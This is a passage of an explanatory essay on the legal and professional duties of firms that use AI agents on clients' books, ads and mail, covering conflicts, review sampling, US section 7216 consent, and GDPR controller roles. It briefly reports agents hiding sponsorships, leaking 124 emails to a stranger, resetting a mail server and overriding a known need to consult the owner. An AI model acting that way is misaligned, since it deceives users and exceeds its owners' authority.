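### One agent on both sides of a deal

Suppose the café's owner wants to buy a bakery that is also a client of the firm. Both owners ask the firm for advice on the price, and the same agent works on both requests. It can see how much the café could borrow and how fast the bakery's sales are falling.

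This is a conflict of interest, because the firm can't get the lowest price for one client and the highest for the other. A firm that owes a client loyalty can't help the other side in that client's deal. Cheong and colleagues note that someone who serves several clients in the same matter needs informed consent from all of them. For that consent to be informed, each owner would have to know that the firm was also advising the other and that one agent had access to both sets of books. A line in the engagement letter saying that the firm has other clients probably wouldn't be enough.

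The firm would have the same conflict if two bookkeepers did the work by hand, but the agent makes it harder to manage. A bookkeeper who has seen the café's borrowing limit knows not to mention it to the bakery, whereas an agent may use any information it has that seems relevant to the task.

Running two copies of the agent with separate memories could prevent that leak. The firm's loyalty would still be divided, because it would direct both copies and earn fees from both sides. The firm could supply each owner with accurate accounts and leave the advice on price to somebody else, or act for only one of them with the other's informed consent.

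Marketing agencies can have this conflict every day without any negotiation. If two florists want to appear in searches for wedding flowers, an agent that raises one florist's bid may increase what the other pays. Holding both bids down would save both clients money, but it could amount to collusion. Kolt warns that agents working for rival sellers may learn to collude. The agency should therefore tell both florists that it acts for a competitor and set their budgets and targets separately.

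The vendor may also have its own interests. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their standing instructions were to promote the sponsors. They also hid the sponsorship from users. If the bookkeeping agent suggests a lender to the café, the firm needs to find out whether the lender is paying the vendor before passing the suggestion on.

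### A mailbox connected without asking

In the third opening example, a personal assistant uses their own subscription to connect an agent to their employer's mailbox. The employer lets the assistant read and answer the mail, but nobody has mentioned AI.

The assistant has probably exceeded their authority whether the agent is a subagent or a tool. If it counted as a subagent, the assistant would need permission to appoint it, and has none. There is no emergency to justify acting without permission, and the employer is probably easy to reach. If the agent is a tool, the assistant must reasonably believe that the employer would accept this particular one. Choosing a courier for a single document is a small decision within the job, but giving another company's software continuing access to the whole mailbox is a much larger one, and the assistant could easily ask first.

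An employer would have good reason to refuse. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which agents handed over 124 emails containing details such as bank accounts and medical records after a stranger described the request as urgent. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one message. In a further case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner about a stranger's request but carried it out anyway. These cases don't show how often such failures happen.

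An employer who finds out about the arrangement and approves it can make it proper from then on. The approval may also cover replies the agent has already sent, but it can't undo a leak.

Firms have the same problem when staff use agents without telling the owner. The owner can't supervise an agent they don't know about, but may still have to answer to the client for its work. ACCA advises staff to tell senior colleagues when they use AI tools, and advises firms to record which tools staff used.

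### Whether checking everything defeats the purpose

If people must check all of an agent's work, there may be little point in using it. If each of the firm's 80 clients has 200 transactions a month, spending even 15 seconds on each of the 16,000 entries would take about 67 hours a month. Human helpers pose the same problem to a lesser degree. Kolt observes that close control reduces the risk of delegating but also removes much of the benefit.

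Checking everything may not work well. ACCA warns of "automation bias", the tendency to prefer a machine's answer even when there is reason to doubt it. Someone who has approved 900 correct entries in a row is unlikely to think much about the next one.

The usual reply is to review riskier work more closely. ACCA recommends this, and the American Bar Association allows something similar in Opinion 512. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts does not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

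OPR's insistence on reviewing "all" AI-created documents seems to leave room for sampling, because its wording concerns documents that go to a client or the IRS. On that reading, a firm could read every return in full and only sample the ledger entries behind it. The Australian Board's call for checks at each step is harder to reconcile with sampling, unless a well-chosen sample counts as a check.

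A sample has to be large enough to be useful. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including an error, while a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Checking 300 entries carefully, at two minutes each, would take ten hours, while glancing at every entry would take 67. The sample could still miss a rare and expensive mistake, so a person should also check every unusually large entry.

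A good test result also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep performing well. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading agents, which found that agents able to do a task often failed to do it consistently. Newer models may be more consistent, but the firm should repeat its tests when the vendor updates the product. ACCA similarly advises caution with a new version until it has proved at least as good as the old one.

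Another approach is to limit what the agent can do. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that the law should focus less on whether a human is nominally involved and more on who gave the system its authority, and that whoever did so should define that authority in advance. Desai and Riedl likewise rely on the connections between programs, which can refuse an action. Limiting the agent leaves less to check, but it doesn't help with a wrong entry that the agent was allowed to make.

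The bookkeeping firm might combine these ideas as follows:

| Work | Who decides, and what a person checks |
| --- | --- |
| Card payments to familiar suppliers | The agent posts them, and staff check a random sample each month |
| New suppliers and unusually large amounts | The agent suggests an entry, and a bookkeeper approves it |
| Repair or improvement, and other tax judgements | A bookkeeper decides, using the documents the agent has found |
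| Tax returns and letters to the tax authority | A qualified person reads all of it before it goes out |
| Acting for two clients in the same deal | The owner decides, after asking both clients |

The agent shouldn't sort its own work into these rows. If it labels the builder's bill as a familiar card payment, staff will check the bill only if it falls in their sample. The ledger software should apply fixed limits on amounts and suppliers, and staff should check some of the agent's "routine" entries for every client.

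## What the client has to agree to

A bookkeeping firm needs a client's permission to use an AI agent on the client's books, however carefully it checks the agent's work. Suppose the café's engagement letter, the contract that sets out the firm's work, includes this sentence: "You authorise us to access your accounts and to use technology, including AI, to provide our services." The firm needs three separate permissions, although this sentence looks like one.

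An accounting firm that uses an AI agent on a café's accounts needs the café's permission to act on them, for example by posting entries or dealing with the tax authority. It also needs permission to disclose what it finds in them to the agent's vendor, which is a separate business. The café also has to agree to let software take steps, such as emailing a supplier, that no person has approved individually.

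A client can decide separately whether its bookkeeper may see its records, whether a software vendor may receive them, and whether an AI agent may act on its accounts. A café that let its bookkeeper see the payroll in 2019 didn't agree to share its employees' wages with a software company. Another client may be happy for a vendor's model to read the client's invoices and suggest entries, as long as a person posts them. A firm that runs a model entirely on its own computers discloses nothing to a vendor, but it should still ask the client before the model starts writing to the client's suppliers.

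An advertiser that links its account to an agency's manager account lets the agency change its bids, but it hasn't agreed to let the agency send its customer list to a vendor or leave an AI agent bidding all night without a spending cap.

Even if the café clearly agrees to let the agent file returns nobody has read, the firm still has a professional duty to review them.

### How section 7216 protects tax information

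In the United States, it is a crime for a tax return preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose or use a client's tax return information unless the client consents or an exception applies. Congress enacted this rule, Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code, in 1971.

*When Is Consent Enough?* (Taylor, 2023) explains that a "preparer" under Section 7216 includes anyone paid to prepare a return or help with one, even casually for a relative, as well as businesses that provide supporting services. The section therefore applies to unlicensed bookkeepers whom the Circular 230 conduct rules may not cover.

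*Tax return information* is anything that someone supplies for, or in connection with, preparing a return. It includes names and addresses, letters from the IRS, the preparer's own worksheets, and even statistics compiled from returns that couldn't be used to identify a taxpayer.

Section 7216 probably doesn't cover information that a firm first obtained for work other than preparing tax returns, though other confidentiality rules still protect it, according to *The many implications of Sec. 7216* in the American journal *The Tax Adviser*. The section may not cover the bank feed that the café connected for its monthly bookkeeping, but it does cover the papers its owner sends in at tax time. One agent may handle both, and the firm would struggle to keep them apart, so it is simpler to treat everything as covered.

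*Disclosure* means making the information known to any person in any manner, and sending a link can count. *Use* means relying on the information as a basis for action. For example, the agent might read the café's return, notice spare cash and suggest a meeting with the firm's wealth manager. The Tax Adviser explains that searching tax data for chances to sell such services requires consent. An agent told to "look for ways to help this client" could run such a search without anyone at the firm intending it.

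The IRS's *Permissible disclosures or uses without consent of the taxpayer* (2016) contains the exceptions to the consent requirement that matter most for agents. Staff of one firm can share a client's information to prepare the return if they are all in the United States. The firm can also send it to another preparer in the country, who may help with the return or provide *auxiliary services*, such as processing and electronic filing. But the second preparer must not provide "substantive determinations or advice affecting the tax liability". A determination is substantive if it involves analysing, interpreting or applying the law.

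A narrower exception covers contractors who work on tax software, for instance by maintaining or testing it. They may receive only the client data they need for that work, and the firm must ensure that each individual who receives it gets a written notice of the legal requirements and penalties.

The regulation illustrates these limits with examples:

| What the firm does | Result |
| --- | --- |
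| Makes the tax decisions, then sends the data to a US company that fills in the return | No consent needed |
| Asks another US firm whether the client can deduct an expense | Consent needed |
| Lets a contractor abroad view data on a US server, without being able to download it | Consent needed |
| Gives client data to its software provider for testing, without the written notice | Unlawful disclosure |

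The third example is awkward for cloud software vendors. Keeping all their data in the United States isn't enough if their support staff can read the café's tax information from another country.

### Whether a cloud agent needs the client's consent

Regulators wrote these exceptions with people and ordinary software in mind, and the exceptions can be read two ways when an agent runs on a vendor's computers.

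On the lenient reading, the vendor is just another processor. AI Lab Library's *Regulatory Foundation, Our Actual Obligations When Using AI on Client Work* says it is generally safe to use a US vendor without separate consent if a contract binds the vendor and the vendor doesn't make substantive tax determinations. The regulation already lets one preparer send data to another to calculate the tax electronically. Supporters can also point out that if an agent is only a tool, the bookkeeper who uses it makes the determination, not the vendor.

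Taylor suggests that some arrangements may not involve disclosure. If only the accountant owns, controls and can access the AI platform, putting data into it may be like saving a file in the firm's own cloud storage.

MY-CPE, which sells training to accountants, reads the rules strictly. It argues that sending identifiable tax information to any outside system is a disclosure because the data have left the firm. It finds no published exception for AI platforms, and doesn't think the allowance for storage, hosting and electronic filing covers software that does substantive analysis. Taylor likewise expects accountants to need consent if an outside company owns, controls or can access the platform, and gives ChatGPT as an example.

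This is hard to settle because the agent may both process a bill and apply tax law to it in one run. With the café's bill from its builder, copying the date and amount is processing, but deciding whether the work was a repair or an improvement means applying tax law.

Having a bookkeeper make the final choice may not solve the problem, because the limit also covers advice. In the regulation's example of the deductible expense, the second firm only advised the first. People who favor the lenient reading can fairly reply that a person at the second firm studied the client's affairs, whereas nobody at the vendor looks at the café's bill. But no IRS ruling supports that reply.

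The exception also requires the recipient to be a preparer. A company that sells a tax agent may well qualify, but AI Lab Library's *The Exceptions Framework* doubts whether general-purpose language models do. A vendor that qualifies becomes subject to section 7216 itself, and one that is a preparer only because it provides auxiliary services can't use the data to build its own list of taxpayers, as the Journal of Accountancy explains.

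The lenient reading looks sound for an agent that only extracts figures and puts them on a form. If the agent also decides how to treat costs, a firm would be wise to get consent, because asking takes little effort and a mistake could be expensive. A preparer convicted under section 7216 faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and may have to pay the costs of prosecution. The maximum fine rises to $100,000 if the offence is connected with identity theft.

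A separate civil law, section 6713, applies even if the preparer didn't act knowingly or recklessly. The penalty is $250 for each unlawful disclosure or use, up to $10,000 a year. A firm that wrongly sent a vendor one file for each of its 80 clients would reach that maximum at the fortieth file.

### What the IRS left open in June 2026

In its June alert, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) reminded practitioners of both penalties but didn't settle which reading is right. In the passages that Current Federal Tax Developments quotes, OPR warns against uploading taxpayer data to "unsecured or public systems" and tells practitioners to use only "secure, enterprise-approved AI". Those passages deal with security, but a vendor that keeps the café's data safe can still be a company the café never agreed to.

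Stromsem's *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice* goes through the alert's requirements section by section and lists no rule on client consent. Verito's *Do Tax Preparers Have to Disclose AI Use to Clients?* answers no, but adds that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, recommends getting a signed disclosure anyway. The "no" is slightly too simple, because OPR also expects firms' billing practices to disclose "the AI activities performed", in general or specific terms as needed.

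The consent rules come from the IRS's *Guidance Necessary To Facilitate Electronic Tax Administration* (2008) and have applied since January 2009, long before bookkeeping agents were on sale. The Tax Adviser reports that the IRS Advisory Council has since asked the agency to revisit its AI guidance and explain more about protecting taxpayer information.

### What a valid US consent contains

Consent under section 7216 must be knowing and voluntary, and the client must give it in writing before the disclosure. Signing afterwards doesn't make an earlier disclosure lawful. The document must name the preparer and the client, state the purpose of the disclosure, and specify what information will be disclosed and to whom, including whether it will go to preparers abroad. The client must sign and date it.

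For a company or partnership, this can all go in the engagement letter. The rules are much stricter for people who file Form 1040, the individual income tax return:

- The consent must be a separate document with wording that the IRS prescribes.
- The client must actively agree, so silence or an opt-out box isn't enough.
- Consent to disclosure and consent to use need separate documents.
- A client whom the firm asks to share a whole return must be able to choose to share less.
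- The firm must give the client a copy and can't change the document after the client signs it.

(Taylor describes the separate-documents rule as if it covered everyone, but The Tax Adviser explains that a business client can agree to both in one document.)

Many small businesses fall under the stricter rules, because a sole proprietor reports the business's profit on Form 1040. If 50 of the bookkeeping firm's 80 clients were sole proprietors, the sentence about AI in their engagement letters would not count as consent under section 7216. The firm would need 50 separate forms for disclosure alone. Each consent lasts one year from the signature unless the form sets a different period, so by default the firm would have to collect them again every year.

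Whether the firm can insist on a signature depends on who receives the data. Taylor explains that a preparer generally can't refuse to serve a client who won't consent to sharing information with third parties, but can require consent to disclosure to another preparer that provides supporting services. If the agent vendor counts as a preparer, the firm may be able to tell the café to accept the vendor or find another bookkeeper. Otherwise, the café can refuse and remain a client.

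### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia requires permission in more situations but makes it easier to give. Under Code item 6 of its conduct rules, tax practitioners need the client's permission before they pass information about the client's affairs to a third party, unless the law requires them to. The Tax Practitioners Board defines a third party as anyone other than the client and the practitioner, so an AI agent's vendor counts as one, whether or not it makes tax decisions. Putting client information into an AI tool can therefore require permission, depending on how the tool works.

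A signed engagement letter may be enough, and the Board accepts that a general authority to disclose information to third parties may be too. It recommends, but does not require, telling clients who will receive their information, where the recipient will store it and whether AI tools may be involved. A client who signed a general authority five years ago, perhaps thinking of an outside payroll company, may therefore have given valid permission for an AI agent without having imagined one.

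UK guidance separates telling the client about AI from getting permission to pass on information. ACCA treats telling the client as a matter of integrity. It suggests saying in the engagement letter that the firm may use AI-enabled software, and asks members to consider telling the client about actual use when they deliver the work. If AI is fundamental to the work, it may be appropriate to tell the client directly before starting. That seems to apply to a firm whose agent does most of the bookkeeping.

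Under its confidentiality rules, ACCA requires members to have "proper and specific authority" to pass on a client's information, unless they have a right or duty to disclose it. A firm could be open about using an agent and still lack this authority. The statement that it "may use AI-enabled software" does not specify what information will be shared or with whom, so it seems weak as specific authority, although a British court might consider what else the client knew.

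ACCA warns that putting client data into a publicly available AI tool without consent is likely to breach confidentiality, and suggests removing anything that identifies the client. An accountant can do that when asking about a point of tax law, but it is hardly practical for an agent working in a client's ledger, which needs the client's identity to keep the books.

In the United States, the AICPA's Confidential Client Information Rule applies alongside section 7216. AICPA members who do tax work must also make reasonable efforts to protect taxpayer information they share with others, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Marketing agencies and personal assistants usually have no comparable professional code, so their clients depend mostly on contracts, employment duties and data protection law.

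### Following one client's consent along the chain

Suppose the café is an American company, so its engagement letter can contain the consent. The firm has chosen the strict reading, and the letter names the agent vendor. The vendor has no language model of its own and sends the café's data to a model supplier. The agent can also call outside tools, such as an online business directory.

| Who passes the data on | What permits it | Where the café's permission runs out |
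| --- | --- | --- |
| The café, to the firm | The engagement letter | At the firm's own staff in the United States |
| The firm, to the agent vendor | The consent naming the vendor | At the purposes in the consent, which might not include training the vendor's models |
| The vendor, to the model supplier | A contract between those two companies | Before this step, unless the consent also names the supplier |
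| The agent, to an outside tool | A setting in the software, or the agent's choice | Before this step, because nobody has asked the café |

The vendor's contract with the model supplier may forbid the supplier to train on the café's data and require it to delete everything within a month. Those promises protect the café, but they are between two other companies, and the vendor can't pass on a permission it never received. Taylor notes that the regulations don't address whether an accountant's consent document can include disclosure or use by a third party, so it's unclear whether the café's original consent could cover everyone further along.

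The exception for other preparers is also weakest here. The supplier's model analyses the builder's bill, whereas the vendor might argue that it only processes data. The supplier is also the company least likely to count as a tax return preparer.

The last step is the hardest to foresee. To find out what the builder does, the agent might send the builder's name, the amount of the bill and the café's address to a directory. If the agent doesn't pick the directory until March, the consent form the café signed in January can't include the directory's name. The firm can avoid this by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools and asking for the café's consent again before adding one that receives its data.

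Companies were passing client data to other companies well before there were agents. In 2022, the news organisation The Markup found that the tax filing companies TaxSlayer, H&R Block and TaxAct had been sharing users' financial information with companies such as Meta and Google. A congressional report the next year alleged numerous violations of section 7216 and encouraged prosecution. According to Taylor, many people defended the sharing as accepted industry practice. Customers who used these websites to file their taxes had little reason to expect that a social media company would get their data.

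### When the client withdraws

A client can withdraw consent under section 7216 at any time, and The Tax Adviser explains that the preparer must then immediately stop disclosing or using the client's tax information. The firm may have to restrict access to its own systems. It also needs a record of what each client has consented to, because its staff won't remember the details for 80 clients.

Cancelling the agent's tokens stops it from receiving new information, but the vendor and its supplier may still hold what they already received. The firm therefore has to notify the vendor, and the vendor has to notify the supplier. None of them can undo the earlier disclosure, and whether they must delete their copies depends mainly on their contracts and data protection law.

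The café may want to withdraw only part of its permission. If the agent sends a customer a rude reminder, the owner might forbid it to send messages but let it keep sorting transactions. If the owner instead objects to the vendor having the data, a bookkeeper will have to do the work by hand. A firm that records a single "AI consent" for each client can't easily follow either instruction, so it should record the three permissions separately.

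Consent can also expire. If a sole proprietor signs a one-year consent on 10 February, it runs out the following February, in the middle of the US tax season. The agent's access token may remain valid for months after that. Unless the firm's software checks the consent's expiry date as well as the token, the agent will keep reading the client's records.

### People in the account who agreed to nothing

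A client can't really consent for everyone whose details are in the accounts. A café's payroll may show a barista's address, wages and court-ordered child support. The mailbox an assistant manages for an employer contains many messages from people who thought they were writing only to the employer.

Rules on professional confidentiality give little protection to other people whose information is in a client's accounts. Section 7216 requires the taxpayer's consent, so a preparer working on a café's return asks the café, not its baristas. Australia's Code item 6 protects information about the client's affairs even if it came from someone else, but only the client has to give permission.

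ACCA raises the problem of third parties, giving the example of a company takeover whose details are covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Similarly, the café might have promised a coffee importer to keep the importer's prices secret. The owner may break that promise by letting an agent vendor see the importer's invoices. The firm should ask about such agreements before it connects the agent, because it has no other way of knowing about them.

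Asking everyone in the clients' records for consent would be impractical. If each of the firm's 80 clients had records on just 50 people, the firm would have to contact 4,000, most of whom have never heard of it. Employees might also feel unable to refuse a request from their boss.

Keeping their details away from the agent is more useful. Payroll software can send the ledger a single monthly total, so the agent sees a wage bill of $14,200 but no names. A personal assistant can keep the agent out of folders that hold medical or staff matters, though it can still see new messages in the inbox before anyone sorts them. For whatever the agent does see, these people have to rely on the duties that data protection law places on those who handle their data.

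### Clients who sign without understanding

A café owner who signs an engagement letter because the taxes are due may not read a sentence about AI on the fourth page, and would probably sign anyway. Section 7216 requires "knowing" consent, and for individuals the request has prescribed wording and its own page. This makes the request easier to notice, but the client may still not understand what an agent will do.

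Firms can reasonably reply that clients don't understand backup systems or tax software either, and hire professionals so that they don't have to. That is a good reason not to make the owner study a list of data centres, but a poor one for hiding what the agent may do unattended. The owner would easily understand that software may write to suppliers without anyone reading the message first, and knows better than the firm which suppliers would take offence.

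Some firms couldn't explain the arrangement to their clients. Taylor notes that it is hard to identify every party that might use the data once an outside platform has it. Before asking clients to agree to anything, a firm should therefore get its vendor to name the model supplier and any connected tools.

After that, the firm can write the three permissions so that the client has something definite to accept or refuse:

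| Permission | Wording that tells the client little | Wording the client can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To act on the account | "We may access your accounts." | "We may post entries and prepare your sales tax returns. We may not make payments or change your bank details." |
| To disclose information | "We may use AI-enabled software." | "We will send your invoices and bank transactions to the two companies named below. We will not send individual wages." |
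| To act unattended | "We may automate some processes." | "The agent may post payments under $500 to suppliers you already use. A bookkeeper approves everything else, including all emails and returns." |

(An American sole proprietor would still need the separate form for disclosure.)

The client should be able to accept or refuse each line of the agreement separately, and should know what happens if they refuse. When a client asks for AI not to be used, ACCA advises its members to acknowledge the request and suggests discussing what the client objects to, since a spreadsheet is very different from generative AI. The client may object only to the line about emails.

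A client who refuses may have to pay more. If doing the café's books by hand takes three extra hours at $60 an hour each month, the firm could reasonably charge $180 more a month. OPR expects firms to pass on savings from AI, so some difference in price makes sense. But a surcharge far above the cost of the extra work would pressure the café to agree, and in the United States it could cast doubt on whether the consent was voluntary.

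The firm also has to be able to work without the agent if a client refuses it. It can test this by switching the agent off for one client and checking that the ledger, bank feed and tax work continue. If the ledger software has only one AI setting for the whole firm, the firm should warn clients before they sign, while they can still choose another bookkeeper.

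## Who answers for the personal data

The barista whose wages are in the café's payroll never agreed to let an AI agent see them. In Europe, she has to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the United Kingdom kept in much the same form after leaving. The GDPR covers *personal data*, which is information about an identifiable living person. That includes the barista's wages and the sales figures of a builder who trades under their own name, but not those of a limited company.

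A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. A *sub-processor* is another company that a processor brings in to handle the same data. The controller has most of the duties. It must have a lawful reason for using the data, tell people what it does with their data, and respond when they ask to see or correct it. A processor mainly has to follow the controller's instructions and keep the data secure.

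### Why the contract doesn't settle the roles

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Under its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), contract terms can help to identify the controller, but what each party actually does is decisive. An agency that decides what to do with an advertiser's customer list is a controller, even if its contract calls it a processor. A company can be a controller for one use of data and a processor for another, because the test applies to each use separately.

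The EDPB says the controller must decide the purpose and the "essential means", which include the kinds of data, how long to keep them and who may have access. A processor can choose practical details such as the software. An AI agent fits this division badly because it is software that usually runs on another company's computers, so whoever chooses the agent also chooses who gets access to the data.

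An agent can't be a controller or a processor, because only a person or an organisation can. The ICO, the UK regulator, writes in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report, that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if organisations try to blame them for errors. The agent vendor is a company, so it can be a controller or a processor.

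### The roles in the three examples

In the EDPB's examples, accountants can be either processors or controllers. According to National Law Review's report on the draft guidelines, a payroll administrator is a processor because the employer has tightly defined the work, even if the administrator picks the software. An accounting firm that carries out an audit often decides for itself what to do with the data, under the laws that govern auditing, which makes it a controller. The EDPB also treats a law firm as a controller when it represents a client in a dispute, since it decides what information to use and how.

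The bookkeeping firm can be a controller for some of its work and a processor for other work. When it prepares the café's tax return, it decides which documents it needs and how long to keep them. It may have to keep some records for years even if the café wants them deleted. In the UK, it must also report suspected money laundering to the authorities, usually without warning the client. A firm with duties like these can't always follow the client's instructions, so it is often a controller in its own right. If it also pays the café's staff from a list the owner sends each month, it is probably a processor for that job.

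When the firm is a controller, the agent vendor is the firm's processor, and the GDPR's rules on processors don't give the café a say in which vendor the firm uses. The café may still have a say under the separate rules on professional confidentiality. The barista benefits because the firm owes duties directly to her and can't send her back to her employer when she asks what data it holds about her.

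A marketing agency is usually a processor, because the advertiser decides to run the campaign, supplies the customer list and says whom to reach, and the agency carries this out. The agent vendor is then a sub-processor. An agency that merges several advertisers' lists to build its own profiles is a controller for that processing. Many bidding agents need no personal data, since they can work from prices and click counts.

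The EDPB regards staff as acting under their employer's authority, so an assistant on the payroll is generally neither controller nor processor, and the employer is the controller of the personal data in the mailbox. But when the assistant connects an agent through a personal subscription, the vendor's contract is with the assistant. The vendor then handles the employer's mail without the contract with the employer that the GDPR requires, and the employer may not know. A freelance assistant would normally be a processor. If the mailbox is purely private, the GDPR doesn't apply to the employer, but it still applies to the vendor.

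| | Bookkeeping firm | Marketing agency | Personal assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Controller of its own records | Controller | Controller |
| Intermediary | Often a separate controller | Usually a processor | Neither, if an employee |
| Agent vendor | The firm's processor | A sub-processor | Should be the employer's processor, but has no contract with the employer |
| Who must approve the vendor under the GDPR | The firm | The advertiser | The employer |

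*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), warns that unqualified staff can now easily set up their own agents outside their organisation's policies. It calls this "BYOAgentic", for "Build Your Own Agentic". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) makes employers responsible for preventing staff from misusing data, through training and technical controls. An employer who has never mentioned AI to an assistant therefore can't put all the blame on the assistant.

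### Article 28 in a chain of four companies

Suppose a shoe shop gives its marketing agency a list of 20,000 customers so that the agency's AI agent can stop showing ads to people who have just bought shoes. The agency passes the list to the agent's vendor, whose product runs on a model supplier's computers. Article 28 of the GDPR applies at each step.

The shop may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data, and it needs a contract that limits the agency to the shop's *documented instructions*. An agent can act on an instruction as vague as "improve our results", but the shop couldn't tell from that what the agent might do with the list. An instruction like "Use the list to exclude anyone who bought in the last 60 days, then delete it" is much better, because both sides can check whether the agent followed it.

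Before the agency gives the vendor any of the data, it needs the shop's written authorisation. This can be *specific*, naming the vendor, or *general*, allowing the agency to choose its sub-processors. Under a general authorisation, the agency must still tell the shop before adding or replacing any sub-processor, in time for the shop to object. The vendor needs authorisation for the model supplier too.

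The agency must also put the same data protection duties in its contract with the vendor, and the vendor must put them in its contract with the model supplier. If the shop has forbidden anyone to train a model on its customers' details, both contracts must include that ban. If the vendor breaks it, the agency remains fully liable to the shop, though compensation for the customers is a separate matter.

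A processor that breaks the rules by setting its own purposes counts as a controller for that use. The vendor would become one if it used the shop's list to train a model to sell to other agencies. It would then need its own lawful reason for using the data, and would normally have to inform the 20,000 people on the list. The AEPD accepts that a supplier's further use of data, such as for retraining or security, may sometimes be legitimate, but expects the original controller to watch for such uses and examine them.

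### How far down the shop must check

Denmark's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a controller has to identify every company in the chain or only the first layer of sub-processors. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that the controller has to identify every company, however low the risk. The shop should always have each company's name, address and contact person available, along with a description of what the company does. The agency should supply these details without being asked and keep them up to date.

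The shop also makes the final decision on each sub-processor. It must check that each one offers sufficient guarantees, but the EDPB lets the depth of the check vary with the risk. The shop may rely on what the agency tells it, and should ask for more if the information looks incomplete or wrong. It doesn't have to collect every contract in the chain. A clear description from the agency may be enough for a shoe shop's email list, but a fertility clinic advertising to former patients ought to check that description for itself.

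The law firm Freshfields says the rule on names is arguably stricter than common practice, in which controllers often identify only the first layer of processors. Slaughter and May criticises the opinion as largely one-size-fits-all, because it sets the same requirements for large, long-term processing and for a trivial amount of data incidental to a service. The firm also points out that processors control, day to day, much of what the controller must answer for.

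The criticism is fair for small clients. If an agency has 40 advertisers and its vendor changes suppliers six times a year, the agency has to send 240 notices, and a shop with three staff is unlikely to study the six it receives. But a list of suppliers is a modest request, and a vendor that can't produce one probably doesn't know where the data go. Without the list, the shop couldn't tell a customer who had received her details or know whom to call after a leak.

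Data may also leave Europe as it passes from one company to the next. If the agent vendor is in Ireland and the model supplier is in the United States, the vendor should prepare the documents that justify the transfer, but the shop must assess them and be able to show them to its regulator. In the EDPB's view, a controller is still responsible when the transfer is between two companies further down the chain. The EDPB's opinions don't bind British regulators, but Article 28 of the UK GDPR has the same rules on authorisation and liability.

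### What the authorities have said about agents

The UK regulator, the ICO, has said the least about how to assign the roles of controller and processor. Its *Tech futures* summary lists working out these roles in the supply chain among the new risks of agentic AI, but doesn't say who holds which. It does say that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, and that the usual duties between controllers and processors still apply. The ICO describes the report as early thinking, not as guidance or a formal expectation.

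The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was more concerned about security. On 12 February 2026, it warned of major risks in AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. An agent with access to many applications can expose all of them if someone takes it over. That risk is a good reason to keep an experimental agent out of an employer's mailbox, but it doesn't determine who the data controller is.

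The Spanish guidance is much more useful on roles. The AEPD treats an agent as a means of carrying out work and starts by asking what role an outside service would have if people did the same work without an agent. It then considers any extra use of data that the technology brings. Applied to the running examples, its approach gives roughly these results:

| What the agent does | Likely role of the outside service |
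| --- | --- |
| Looks up a tax rate, without identifying the user | None |
| Sends text with no personal data to a translation service, which keeps a history for that user | Processor, for the user's data |
| Sends an invoice with a customer's name to a service that extracts the figures | Processor |
| Files the café's payroll return with the tax authority | Separate controller |
| Runs on the vendor's own servers with the firm's data | The vendor is a processor |

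(Where the intermediary is itself a processor, as the agency usually is, "processor" in the right-hand column becomes "sub-processor".)

The second row involves personal data even though the text contains none, because a history of the bookkeeper's requests to the agent is information about the bookkeeper. The AEPD also expects controllers to tell people about any new recipients of their data and to update their internal records of how they use it. A bookkeeping firm that changes only its software may therefore have to revise its privacy notice.

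### When nobody told the agent to do it

Suppose the agent finds that customers who buy orthopaedic insoles rarely return their shoes, so it puts these customers in a separate group and bids more to reach them. The shop asked only to exclude recent buyers, and nobody at the agency chose the new group. The group may also reveal something about people's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. The ICO warns that agents may infer such information while pursuing an unrelated goal.

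After a single mistake, the agency could plausibly argue that it hasn't become a controller, because it never decided on this use of the data. The mistake looks more like a failure to follow the shop's instructions. That isn't much of an excuse, though, because, as the ICO observes, organisations may not fully control what an agent does but still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. If the agency finds the group, likes the results and keeps using it, the agency has decided on that use of the data, and the case for calling it a controller becomes strong.

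The AEPD describes four levels of autonomy, ranging from an agent that only proposes actions to one that acts while a person watches. It makes the controller responsible for choosing the level, and for justifying that choice with evidence and documenting it for each use of data. Somebody at the agency probably sets the level in the vendor's product. The shop's instructions should therefore specify the level, because otherwise the agency makes a decision that belongs to the shop.

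### Separate memory for separate tasks

These roles depend on the purpose for which data is used, and an agent that remembers earlier work can make that purpose unclear. The AEPD distinguishes memory shared across the whole organisation from memory limited to one use of data, one case or one user. A developer can put everything in a single store and let the agent pick out what seems relevant, or build a separate store for each task.

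The bookkeeping firm can put a rule on how to record mileage in the shared part, because the rule identifies nobody. The barista's court-ordered child support belongs with the café's payroll, where the agent can't reach it while writing to a coffee supplier. One bookkeeper's preference for short emails should affect only that bookkeeper's drafts. The AEPD would divide stored passwords in the same way, so that the agent can't use a password supplied for payroll for another purpose. Keeping data separate also reduces the risk of leaks between clients.

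Telling the agent to ignore data doesn't keep that data separate. The AEPD makes this distinction for memory, between switching it off and prompting the agent to disregard what it has stored.

An agency's legal role can also change when its agent shares memory between clients. If the agent learns from one shop's account that advertisements showing prices work better on Fridays, it can use this for other advertisers without using anyone's personal data, though the shop's contract might forbid it. But if it remembers which of the shop's customers respond to discounts and targets them for a rival, the agency is using the shop's data for a purpose the shop never set.

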